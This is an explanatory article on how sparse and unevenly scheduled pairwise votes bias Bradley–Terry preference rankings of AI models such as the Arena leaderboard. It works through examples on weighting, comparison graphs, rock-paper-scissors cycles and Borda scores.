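# How sparse and non-random comparisons bias preference rankings of AI models

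## How do pairwise votes become a ranking of AI models?

A preference ranking orders AI models by how people judge their answers. People read two answers to the same prompt (the question or task a user types in) and pick the better one. A statistical formula then turns many of these choices into one score per model. Developers of language models cite these rankings widely and use the same kind of choice to train new models.

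Rankings are always based on incomplete data. Many pairs of models are never compared, and voters choose their own prompts and whether to take part. Some of these gaps only make the scores less precise, but others bias them, so the ranking stays wrong however many people vote. The effect of a gap depends partly on how the formula uses the votes.

### A single vote

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, then took its present name. The platform had collected about 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it and its statistics. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

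A visitor types a prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes from the LMSYS years, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the names after the vote and draws a new pair for the next prompt. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that the ranking excludes those votes, along with any cast after the names are revealed. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation out of the vote, but it doesn't affect which models are compared or what people ask them.

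### Why a count of wins is not enough

Ranking models by the share of votes each one wins can mislead when they face different opponents. For example, if model X wins 60 of 100 matches against Y, Y wins 240 of 300 against Z, and X and Z never meet, the win rates are 60% for X, 70% for Y (280 of 400) and 20% for Z. Y ranks first even though X won most of their direct matches, because Y played 300 of its 400 matches against a weak opponent.

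Arena deals with this through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and the higher-scored model's chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related, which is why press reports often call Arena's scores Elo scores.

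Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. X's odds against Y are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and Y's odds against Z are 240 to 60, or 4. X's odds against Z must then be 1.5 × 4 = 6, a predicted win rate of 86%, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. This step lets the method rank models that nobody has compared directly, but it also creates much of the method's risk, because the 86% depends on the assumption that odds multiply, and no votes between X and Z have tested it.

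A list of 427 models contains 90,951 possible pairs, each of which could have its own win rate. Bradley–Terry replaces these win rates with 426 free numbers, one fewer than the number of models, because only differences between scores matter and one score can be fixed arbitrarily. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out a limitation of this simplification, which is that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

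### How the scores fit the votes

The fit picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Write p_ij for the predicted chance that i beats j, m_ij for the number of times the two met, and w_i for the total wins of model i. If s_i rises slightly, the log-probability of each win over j rises at the rate 1 − p_ij, and the log-probability of each loss to j falls at the rate p_ij. At the best fit these gains and losses cancel, which leaves one condition for every model:

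w_i = Σ_j m_ij · p_ij

Across all the matches a model played, its actual wins must equal its predicted wins. The scores in the example satisfy this exactly. The predicted wins are 100 × 0.6 = 60 for X, 100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.8 = 280 for Y, and 300 × 0.2 = 60 for Z.

Once the schedule of matches is fixed, the votes affect the fitted scores only through each model's total wins, so it makes no difference which opponents a model beat. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three results in which K beats L, L beats M, and M beats K. Reversing all three leaves every model with the same number of wins, so the fitted scores do not change. The schedule affects the scores directly through the match counts m_ij, so the ranking depends on which models met as much as on which models won.

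The basic formula does not account for ties. Analysts can count a tie as half a win for each side, or use one of the extended models that Fang and colleagues list, which assign ties their own probability.

Developers use the same formula to fit reward models, which predict how good an answer is and are then used to train other models. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt instead of a whole AI model, and the difference between two answers' scores gives the chance that a rater prefers the first.

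### Rating points and what a lead is worth

Arena reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry score by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding the same constant for every model converts it to this scale. X's lead of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 over Y becomes about 70 points.

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) followed with 1505 points from 72,099 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the ranking by the Chinese news site IT之家. A two-point lead gives a model a 50.3% chance of winning. By late November, several newer models had passed both. The table gives five entries from the 30 November digest, with the last column calculated from the formula.

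| Model | Rating points | Margin | Votes | Leader's predicted chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High), rank 1 | 1527 | ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High), rank 2 | 1520 | ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), rank 3 | 1512 | ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| Muse Wonder (Max), rank 4 | 1512 | ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High), rank 7 | 1503 | ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |

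These leads are narrow. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 222 points below the leader, should win about 22% of the votes between the two.

Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst rank that the margins allow. Arena defines a model's worst rank as one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above that model's lower limit. Gemini 4 Carbon's lower limit is 1517, and on the rounded figures only Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder among the other models in the top ten have upper limits above that. Its spread therefore runs from first to fourth.

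For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength whose scores are well known, the 95% margin is about 681/√n rating points. This gives 10.4 for Gemini 4 Carbon, close to the published 10, and 9.1 for Gemini 4 Neon, a little more than the published 8. For the three models in the table with more than 17,000 votes, it gives slightly less than the published margins, presumably because some of their matches were lopsided and their opponents' scores are uncertain too. By the same rule, two models need roughly 19,000 votes each before a 7-point gap between them exceeds its own margin, and some 230,000 each for a 2-point gap. The September leaders had far fewer votes than that.

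### What more votes can and cannot repair

Too few votes make a model's score imprecise, meaning that it scatters around the right value. This scatter shrinks as votes accumulate. Bias shifts the score consistently away from the right value, and collecting more votes in the same way does not reduce it. The right value is defined only once we specify what the ranking measures and how the votes were collected.

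A ranking's *target population* is the mix of opponents, prompts and raters it is meant to represent. Arena presents its text ranking as showing which model is best at everyday chat, so its target seems to be ordinary users' everyday conversations. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but nobody sampled them from any population.

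The *comparison design* is the rule, planned or not, that decides which models are compared, how often, on which prompts and by whom. Arena sets part of it deliberately, such as the rates at which it draws and retires models, and the public determines the rest. Designs also change over time. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random ones, and on 12 May it began to count those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that the prompts in these battles are longer and harder than before and more often about coding. The new votes also favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each of these two effects, to keep them out of the models' scores. Analysts can make such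 corrections when they know what to look for and have recorded it.

The *comparison graph* has one node per model and a link between any two models that have been compared directly. X, Y and Z form a chain with two links. Ranking all the models together requires a path of links between every pair. If no path joins two groups, the votes can't determine how far one group is above the other. The graph also shows where votes are thin. Between IT之家's digest of 23 November and the next one a week later, Gemini 4 Argon gained 1,663 votes. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, gained none, and its count fell by seven, perhaps because the site's filters removed a few votes. Its margin stayed at ±10, and the design was not collecting the votes that would narrow it.

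Suppose a model wins 70% of its votes on coding prompts and 40% on writing prompts, always against the same opponent. If the target population is half coding and half writing, the model's true win rate is 55%. But if 80% of the votes come from coding prompts, the expected win rate in the data is 64%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 votes to 100,000 shrinks the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the estimate stays centered on 64%.

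Uneven matchups don't necessarily cause such a shift. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly for the target population, the same scores would fit every pair of opponents, and a lopsided schedule would only make the estimates less precise. Fang and colleagues add a second condition that statistical analyses usually assume, which is that the choice of which competitors to compare must not depend on how strong they are. They warn that in real networks this choice and the competitors' strength may be related.

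### Missing votes and how to weight for them

Any vote that the target population would have cast but the study did not collect is missing data. Statisticians classify missing data by what its absence depends on.

- Votes are *missing completely at random* if their absence has nothing to do with the models, the prompts or the voters. A server fault that deletes every hundredth vote is an example.
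- Votes are *missing at random* if their absence depends only on things that the platform has recorded. Users may vote less often after writing prompts than after coding prompts, for instance, while those who vote and those who don't would choose alike on each type of prompt.
- Votes are *missing not at random* if their chance of being absent depends on the unseen vote itself, as when people who would have preferred model B tend to leave without clicking.

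The middle term is unfortunate, since votes that are missing at random can still distort a plain average badly. They are, however, open to repair by *inverse probability weighting*, which means counting each observed vote in proportion to one over the probability that it was collected. Take the same model again, with 1,000 coding prompts and 1,000 writing prompts, and let users vote after 80% of the first and 20% of the second:

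Unweighted: (560 + 80) wins / (800 + 200) votes = 64%

Weighted: (560/0.8 + 80/0.2) / (800/0.8 + 200/0.2) = 1,100/2,000 = 55%

Each writing vote counts as five votes. This weighting widens the margin of error, because half of the result now depends on 200 votes.

Arena also weights its votes. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, includes reweighting for models with fewer battles, and the site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the scores therefore remain unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. This claim is reasonable for the choice of models, because the platform sets those probabilities and so knows them, although it has no votes to reweight for a pair it never draws. The claim does not extend to prompts and voters, because nobody knows the probability that a given person visits the site, asks a given question and stays to vote. If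 that probability depends on which answer the person would have preferred, nobody can work out the right weights from the recorded votes alone.

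## How many links between models does a reliable ranking need?

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, missing links in the comparison graph make the scores less precise, but they don't favour any model once every remaining link has many votes.

This follows from the fitting condition that each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If models i and j meet m_ij times, i's wins over j average m_ij times its true chance of beating j. The true scores therefore satisfy the fitting condition on average under any schedule, even if many m_ij are zero. If a path of links joins every pair of models, the fitted scores approach the true ones as votes accumulate on every link. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites this as the standard result for a fixed number of competitors.

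A ranking needs at least one link fewer than the number of models, which for Arena's text ranking is under 0.5% of the possible links. A graph that connects all the models with that few links is a *spanning tree*. It is enough to define a ranking, but usually a very imprecise one.

### When the votes give no finite scores

A connected graph isn't quite enough, because the fit also depends on who won. The exact condition, which Lester Ford published in 1957, is that however the models are split into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes two ways this condition can fail. If the two groups never met, the graph is unconnected. If they met and group A won every time, no set of scores fits best, because raising all of A's scores by the same amount always makes its wins over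 the other group more probable without changing the predictions within either group, so the gap between the groups grows without limit.

A single competitor with no wins is enough to leave the ordinary fit without a solution. This happened in the 2008 National Football League (NFL) season, when the Detroit Lions lost every game, as Yan (2014) points out in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*. Whelan, a mathematician, describes a method that finds which pairs have infinite or undetermined gaps and still calculates the rest as usual.

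Analysts more often force the scores to be finite. Fang and colleagues note that they can do this by penalizing extreme scores or by using a prior distribution, which is an assumption made before any votes arrive about which scores are plausible. Yan instead gives both competitors in every pair that has met a small number ε of artificial wins against each other. In Yan's example, competitor 1 beat competitor 4 in their only match, and no other result links their two groups. The order of the four competitors is the same for six values of ε between 0.001 and 2, but the size of competitor 1's lead over competitor 4 depends on which value the analyst chooses. Converted to rating points, that lead is about 1,200 at the smallest value and 70 at the largest.

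Imprecise scores are a more common problem on large AI leaderboards than violations of Ford's condition, which are rare because even weak models win some votes. A model that wins 22% of its votes, the predicted rate for Granite 4.1 8B against the leader, has less than a 1% chance of losing 20 in a row.

### Precision as electrical resistance

Take one link on its own, with m_ij votes of which model i wins a share p. That share has a variance of p(1 − p)/m_ij. The fit turns it into a score difference, ln(p/(1 − p)), which moves by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of change in p. Multiplying the variance by the square of that rate gives

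variance of (s_i − s_j) = 1 / (m_ij · p_ij · (1 − p_ij))

The denominator is the link's *information*. It equals a quarter of the number of votes when the models are evenly matched but only 9% when one side wins 90% of the time, so lopsided matchups add little precision.

A graph of such links behaves like an electrical circuit in which each link is a wire whose conductance (how easily current flows) equals the link's information. Han and colleagues prove that, in large samples and when the graph meets certain connectivity conditions, the variance of the difference between two scores equals the *effective resistance* between their nodes. This is the voltage needed to push one unit of current in at one node and out at the other.

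As in any circuit, resistances then add along a chain, and conductances add across parallel routes. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, the information is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 on the link between X and Y and 300 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 48 on the link between Y and Z, so the variance of the gap between X and Z is 1/24 + 1/48 = 0.0625. The standard error is the square root, 0.25, or 43 rating points. X's estimated lead over Z is 311 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 85, and its predicted win rate is 86%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 91%.

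Resistance also shows where extra votes are wasted. Imagine two clusters of models, each with millions of votes inside it, joined by a single link of 50 evenly split votes:

- information on the bridge: 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5
- variance across the bridge: 1/12.5 = 0.08
- standard error: √0.08 ≈ 0.283, or about 49 rating points
- 95% interval: about ±96 rating points

Current between the clusters has to cross the bridge, so adding votes inside the clusters can't bring the margin below 96 points. Spreading the same 50 votes over several pairs of models doesn't lower this limit, because their combined conductance is still at most 12.5. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 4,600 votes between the clusters.

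The resulting error moves every model in a cluster together. If the two clusters are equally strong, the fit will place one at least 50 points above the other in about three samples out of ten. The ranking would then have a whole cluster in the wrong place, with the order inside each cluster almost perfect. This is imprecision, not bias, because either cluster is equally likely to be ranked higher and more votes across the bridge would correct the error.

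### Incomplete blocks and the value of balance

Designers of experiments faced the same problem long before leaderboards existed. The full title of Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper is "Rank analysis of incomplete block designs: I. The method of paired comparisons". A *block* is a set of treatments compared under the same conditions, such as the samples one taster tries in one sitting. The block is *incomplete* if it can't hold all the treatments, so a pairwise vote is an incomplete block of size two. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his own interest to sensory testing, where judging a few samples at a time is easier and less tiring.

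A *balanced incomplete block design* has blocks of equal size, uses every treatment in the same number of blocks, and puts every pair of treatments together in the same number of blocks. For example, seven treatments can be arranged in seven blocks of three so that each treatment appears three times and each pair appears together once. With blocks of two, the design is balanced when every pair appears equally often.

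The resistance rule shows what balance buys. The table compares four ways to spend 9,000 votes on ten evenly matched models.

| Design | Links | 95% margin, best-measured pair | 95% margin, worst-measured pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: 200 votes on every pair | 45 | ±22 | ±22 |
| Star: nine models each meet one hub model 1,000 times | 9 | ±22 | ±30 |
| Chain: each neighbouring pair meets 1,000 times | 9 | ±22 | ±65 |
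| Two balanced clusters of five, with a 50-vote bridge | 21 | ±20 | ±101 |

With 200 votes per pair, the balanced design measures each pair as precisely as the star or the chain measures a linked pair with 1,000, because the balanced design also has many indirect routes between the two models. It therefore gives all 45 pairs the precision that the star and the chain give to only nine. The position of the links matters as well as their number. The clustered design has more than twice as many links as the chain, but its worst margin is wider.

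Bradley notes that pairs can be compared unequal numbers of times as long as the design is connected, but that balanced experiments are more efficient when the experimenter cares equally about all the comparisons. If the experimenter only wants to know which of the top five models is best, votes among the bottom fifty are of little use.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, none of them between versions 3 and 4. The fitted scores give version 3 a predicted 62% chance of beating version 4. Applying the resistance rule to the published counts gives version 3 a lead of 82 rating points with a margin of ±98, so the test can't show which of these two versions people prefer. The 372 comparisons provide about as much information on this question as 51 direct comparisons would have.

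### Leagues that seldom meet

Sports leagues routinely rank teams that have not all played each other. The NFL splits its 32 teams into two conferences of 16, and each team meets only 13 of the other 31 in a regular season. Under the 2008 schedule, each team played 4 of its 16 games against the other conference, for a total of 64 such games.

Even if all 64 cross-conference games were between equal teams, their information would total only 16. The margin on any comparison across the conferences would be at least ±85 rating points, and a lead of 85 points corresponds to a 62% chance of winning a game. One season therefore leaves doubt about which conference is stronger, even before counting the uncertainty about each team's rating within its own conference. Yan notes that comparisons are even sparser in American college football, which has hundreds of teams that each play at most a few tens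 of games.

AI leaderboards can develop the same shape over time. If a site retires most of its old models before most of the new ones arrive, only the models whose time on the site overlaps connect the two generations.

### What happens when links are removed

Two experiments from 2026 varied which models were compared while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, resampled real votes from LMArena on the 30 models with the most comparisons. They began with a random graph that linked each model to ten others, then added 150 votes per round using one of two designs. One design repeated the same pairings inside ten fixed groups of three models, while the other drew new random pairings across all 30. After ten rounds, both designs had 1,650 votes, and each model had appeared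 in exactly 110.

The random pairings gave smaller errors, measured as the largest difference between any model's score and its score computed from a separate fifth of the votes. This held for both the Bradley–Terry fit and Rank Centrality, which scores models by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The two designs had the same number of votes per model, so those counts would not have revealed the difference in error.

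Yang and Ma explain the result through the graph's *algebraic connectivity*, which is small when a few weak links are all that hold large parts of the graph together. To calculate it, give each model a number x_i, with the numbers averaging zero, and find the lowest possible value of

Σ m_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ x_i²

where the top sum runs over all pairs. For two clusters with a weak bridge, setting x to +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other makes the ratio small, since only the bridge votes contribute to the top. At 1,650 votes the median connectivity was 8.0 for the repeated groups and 95.0 for the random pairings.

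In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept only a random connected subset of the links between models, spread the same total number of comparisons evenly over it, and correlated the new ranking with the one from the full design. With a spanning tree, the fewest links that connect every model, the correlation was 0.613. This used 4.4% of the links. Doubling the share to 8.9% raised the correlation to 0.835. Between 13% and 44%, it varied from 0.87 to 0.93 without rising steadily. The judges were language models, and the rankings came from an extended Bradley–Terry model that estimates how sharply each judge tells good answers from bad ones. The figures may therefore not carry over to human votes, though the circuit rules do predict the steep early gain.

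Han and colleagues' work also offers an explanation for the levelling-off. They show that in a well-connected graph where each pair meets at most once, the resistance between competitors i and j is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d is the number of comparisons each has taken part in and every comparison counts as one unit of conductance. For evenly matched models the variance is then about 4/d_i + 4/d_j. Once the graph is well connected, spreading a fixed number of votes over more links therefore gains little, and a model's margin depends mostly on its own vote count. The rule of thumb for Arena's margins, 681/√n, is the special case in which the opponent's score is already well known.

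### Error bounds for any graph

The formulas above work well when a few competitors have many votes each. But leaderboards keep adding models, so the number of scores to estimate grows with the data. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved in 1999 that all the scores still converge together on their true values if every pair is compared. Later work extended this to random graphs in which every pair has the same, independent chance of a link. By 2022, the proofs required only about as many links as it takes to connect a random graph. That is roughly ln(n) links per model, where n is the number of models, and ln(n) is about 6 for 427 models.

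Real schedules are more likely to choose some pairs of models than others, and results for such uneven schedules came with restrictions. In several of these results, the guarantee weakened as the gap between the most and least frequently chosen pairs grew, so extra votes on a popular matchup could make the error bound worse.

Two papers dated 6 October 2026 remove most of these restrictions. Yang and Ma prove that for any fixed graph with enough algebraic connectivity, the largest error in any score is at most of order 1/√connectivity, ignoring logarithmic factors and the spread of the true scores. Extra comparisons never lower the connectivity, so they never worsen the bound. In the LMArena test, the bound for the repeated groups is about 3.5 times the bound for the random pairings.

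Han and colleagues' bound differs from pair to pair because one part depends on the resistance between the two competitors. The other part depends on the connectivity of the whole graph. A ranking can therefore be reliable for two heavily compared models and poor for two others. Both papers' bounds describe how errors shrink as links and votes accumulate. Neither paper gives a numerical constant that would turn its bound into a margin for a particular leaderboard, so the margins come from the resistance formula.

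Han and colleagues also show why the fit is unbiased only in large samples. In their example, two models never meet each other, but each meets every other model L times. The stronger wins two-thirds of its votes and the weaker wins one-third. On average, the fit overstates the gap between them by about 3/(4L), or 130/L rating points, without reversing their order. With 100 votes per link, the bias is 1.3 points on a true gap of 241. Adding opponents reduces the scatter but not the bias, which shrinks only when each link gets more votes.

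### Links as a test of the formula

All of these guarantees assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true, and a sparse graph makes this hard to check. The number of independent checks is the number of links minus the number of free score differences. Bradley's taste test has five links and three free differences, which leaves two checks. If the model is true, the test statistic for two checks should average about 2. It was 2.02, so those data give no reason to doubt the model.

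A spanning tree has no spare links for checking the scores. The sparsest graph in Xu and colleagues' study connected 45 models with 44 links, leaving 44 score differences to estimate. A plain Bradley–Terry fit can match any set of win rates on such a graph perfectly, as long as both models on each link win at least once. The scores of X, Y and Z can't be checked either, because they would fit the recorded votes just as well if Z in fact beat X in most direct votes.

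## Why can the choice of opponents change who ranks first?

The guarantees for sparse graphs assume that one set of scores reproduces the win rate of every pair of models. If no set of scores can do that, the Bradley–Terry model is *misspecified*. The fit still produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on which models were compared with each other, and collecting more votes under the same schedule does not remove this dependence.

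### A compromise set by the schedule

Let q_ij be the true chance that model i beats model j, with p_ij still the predicted chance. With many votes, i's wins over j come close to m_ij · q_ij, so the fitting condition becomes

Σ_j m_ij · (q_ij − p_ij) = 0, for every model i

If the statistical model is correct, the true scores satisfy this condition no matter how often each pair is compared. If it is misspecified, some errors must remain, and the condition only requires that each AI model's errors, weighted by the number of comparisons, sum to zero. An error on a pair compared 800 times therefore counts eight times as much as the same error on a pair compared 100 times.

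Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, in general, the fit minimizes the average mismatch between true and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They measure mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that for nearly even matchups the fit is close to a weighted least-squares fit. It chooses scores whose differences best match the observed log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that one model beats the other), weighting each squared error by the pair's share of the votes.

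### Rock, paper, scissors

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with three players: one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. The problem also arises when the results are less certain. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each 70% of the time. Rock meets scissors 800 times, and the other two pairs meet 100 times each.

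| Pair | Matches | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate | Actual minus fitted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock against scissors | 800 | 70% | 66.4% | +28.5 |
| Rock against paper | 100 | 30% | 58.5% | −28.5 |
| Paper against scissors | 100 | 30% | 58.5% | −28.5 |

The two errors for each of rock, paper and scissors cancel, as the fitting condition requires. The fit places rock 119 rating points above scissors, with paper midway between them. It therefore predicts that rock will usually beat paper, when in fact paper usually beats rock.

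Rock leads scissors by 119 points, and the usual margin of error is about ±25, so the lead looks conclusive. A thousand times as many votes would shrink the margin to less than one point and leave the lead at 119. If the three pairs met equally often, each option would win half its matches and all three would tie. Paper would rank first if paper against rock were the most common pairing. Spearing and colleagues make the general point that "any illusory ranking can result" from an uneven schedule. They also note that equal pairing corrects the ranking but not the predicted win rates, because the fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair.

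### A reversal without a circle

The choice of opponents can change who ranks first even when the head-to-head results give a clear order. In one setting of an example from Xing, A beats B about 60% of the time, B beats C about 88% of the time, and A beats C about 60% of the time. These rates violate the Bradley–Terry model because, under that model, multiplying the odds that A beats B by the odds that B beats C gives A a 92% win rate against C.

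With 100 votes on each pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128, and B's fitted score is about 20 points higher than A's. If another 100 votes are added between A and B, and A again wins 60% of them, A's score is about 17 points higher than B's. The order changes because A and B were compared more often, even though voters' preferences stayed the same.

Xing's proposed explanation is that raters notice some differences more easily than others. A may be much better than C in ways that raters notice only if they read carefully, while C's faults are obvious when it is compared with B. We cannot use the votes alone to distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that raters overlook.

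A circle can also arise when every rater is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three raters are enough. If one prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Pooling different kinds of prompts can also produce a circle.

### Giving every pair equal weight

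If the schedule gives pairs the wrong weights, the obvious fix is to replace those weights. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this, which they credit to the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper. It weights each vote in proportion to one over its pair's share of all votes, which is inverse probability weighting applied to pairs.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the common pair has 80% of the votes, so each of its votes counts 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each of the other pairs has 10%, so their votes count 10 each. The weighted wins are then:

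- rock: 560 × 1.25 + 30 × 10 = 1,000
- paper: 70 × 10 + 30 × 10 = 1,000
- scissors: 240 × 1.25 + 70 × 10 = 1,000

Every pair now carries the same total weight, and the three options tie.

Weighting again reduces precision. The weighted gap between rock and paper has a 95% margin of about ±47 points, compared with ±28 if the same 1,000 votes had been spread evenly over the three pairs. The loss of precision grows as pairs get rarer. If rock and paper had met only four times, each of those votes would count 200 times as much as a vote between rock and scissors.

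Weighting can't correct for pairs that were never compared. If rock and paper have no matches, the remaining votes show only that rock usually beats scissors and scissors usually beats paper. The fit then places rock 294 points above paper and predicts that rock will win 84% of their matches, when it would actually win 30%. If the missing pair is rock and scissors instead, scissors comes first and rock comes last. As with the chain of X, Y and Z, the votes contain no sign of either mistake.

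Giving every listed opponent equal weight is also a choice of target population, the field against which a model's strength is measured. Adding a clone (a near-copy of a listed model) changes that population. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) makes this choice by defining its scores as the unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds of all possible pairs. The schedule of comparisons then affects how precisely an analyst can estimate the scores, but not what the scores mean.

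### Ranking by average win rate

The *Borda score* is a competitor's average chance of beating the others, with each opponent counting equally. Calculating it doesn't require any assumption about how odds multiply. In the rock-paper-scissors example, all three options have a Borda score of 50%, regardless of the schedule.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as the Borda score when every pair of models has the same number of matches, or the same weight. A model's fitted score then rises with its total wins, which equal the Borda score multiplied by a constant when match counts are equal. The two orders can differ when match counts are unequal, unless the Bradley–Terry model is true.

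A ranking built on the Bradley–Terry model can disagree with Borda even when the model is only slightly wrong. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that a departure of order 1/√n is enough, where n is the number of competitors. They measure departure as roughly the typical gap, across all pairs, between the true win rates and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. For 427 AI models, 1/√n is about 0.05, or five percentage points, though the theorem gives only the rate at which the threshold shrinks, not its exact size. A gap of this order can arise when one competitor's results depart substantially from the Bradley–Terry model and all the other pairs fit it exactly.

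Makur and Singh's framework computes Bradley–Terry scores from a random walk, as Rank Centrality does, rather than from the likelihood fit that Arena uses. A random walk can produce a different ranking from Borda even when every pair of models is compared equally often, while the likelihood fit can do so only when some pairs are compared more often than others.

The Borda score is also useful when one score per model is enough but the curve that turns a score gap into a win rate doesn't have the Bradley–Terry shape. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, estimates this curve from the data, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the chance of winning. The estimated curve can have flat stretches, where two different scores imply the same win rates, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by the Borda score calculated from the curve.

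A model that beats every other model head to head, called a *Condorcet winner*, does not always have the highest Borda score. In Xing's example, A wins both of its matchups but has a Borda score of 60%, while B has 64%. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner among the models it selected from Chatbot Arena's public votes, even though the preferences as a whole don't meet stricter conditions for a consistent order. Borda is better for finding a model that is strong against the whole field, but someone who wants a model that no single rival beats is better served by the Condorcet winner.

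### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The *Hodge decomposition* measures how far a set of results is from any one-score ranking. It starts from each pair's log-odds and adds them up around a loop of competitors. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum must be zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in a connected graph, some set of scores reproduces them exactly.

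When the sums are not zero, the decomposition splits the log-odds into a consistent part, which is the set of score differences closest to the data, and a cyclic part, which is the remainder. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the original log-odds, so analysts can report each part's share of that total.

In Xing's example, the log-odds are in the ratio 1 for A over B, 5 for B over C, and −1 for C over A. These sum to 5 around the loop, and with equal weights the cyclic part of each link is a third of that sum. Subtracting it leaves −2/3 for A over B, so the consistent part ranks B above A. The cyclic share is 31%, even though the majorities form no cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. In an incomplete graph, where some pairs are never compared, some longer loops contain no triangles, and the decomposition can separate these loops from cycles among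 three competitors.

The consistent and cyclic shares also depend on how often each pair is compared, if the calculation weights pairs by their votes. Rock, paper and scissors are 100% cyclic when all three pairs are compared equally often. When the pairs have 800, 100 and 100 matches, the same preferences appear to be 58% consistent ranking and 42% cyclic. A small cyclic share on a leaderboard therefore partly reflects how often the site chose to compare each pair.

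Balanced pairing doesn't fully solve this for votes. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain that a balanced design recovers the consistent part when results are measured amounts, such as points scored. With wins and losses, the Bradley–Terry fit uses a curve to convert score gaps into win probabilities, so its result can differ from the consistent part. For win rates of 60%, 60% and 88%, B leads A by about 45 points in the consistent part, compared with 20 in the Bradley–Terry fit.

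Spearing and colleagues instead model the misfit directly, by adding an adjustment for each pair to the difference between the two scores. Because there are too many pairs to estimate each adjustment separately, their method sorts the pairs into a few groups and gives every pair in a group the same adjustment. In each of nine American League baseball seasons, it predicted held-out games better than the Bradley–Terry model.

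### How intransitive are votes between AI models?

Human votes on AI models depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but the measured departure is small. Xing started from 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, dropped the ties, and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, with a cyclic share of 4.2%.

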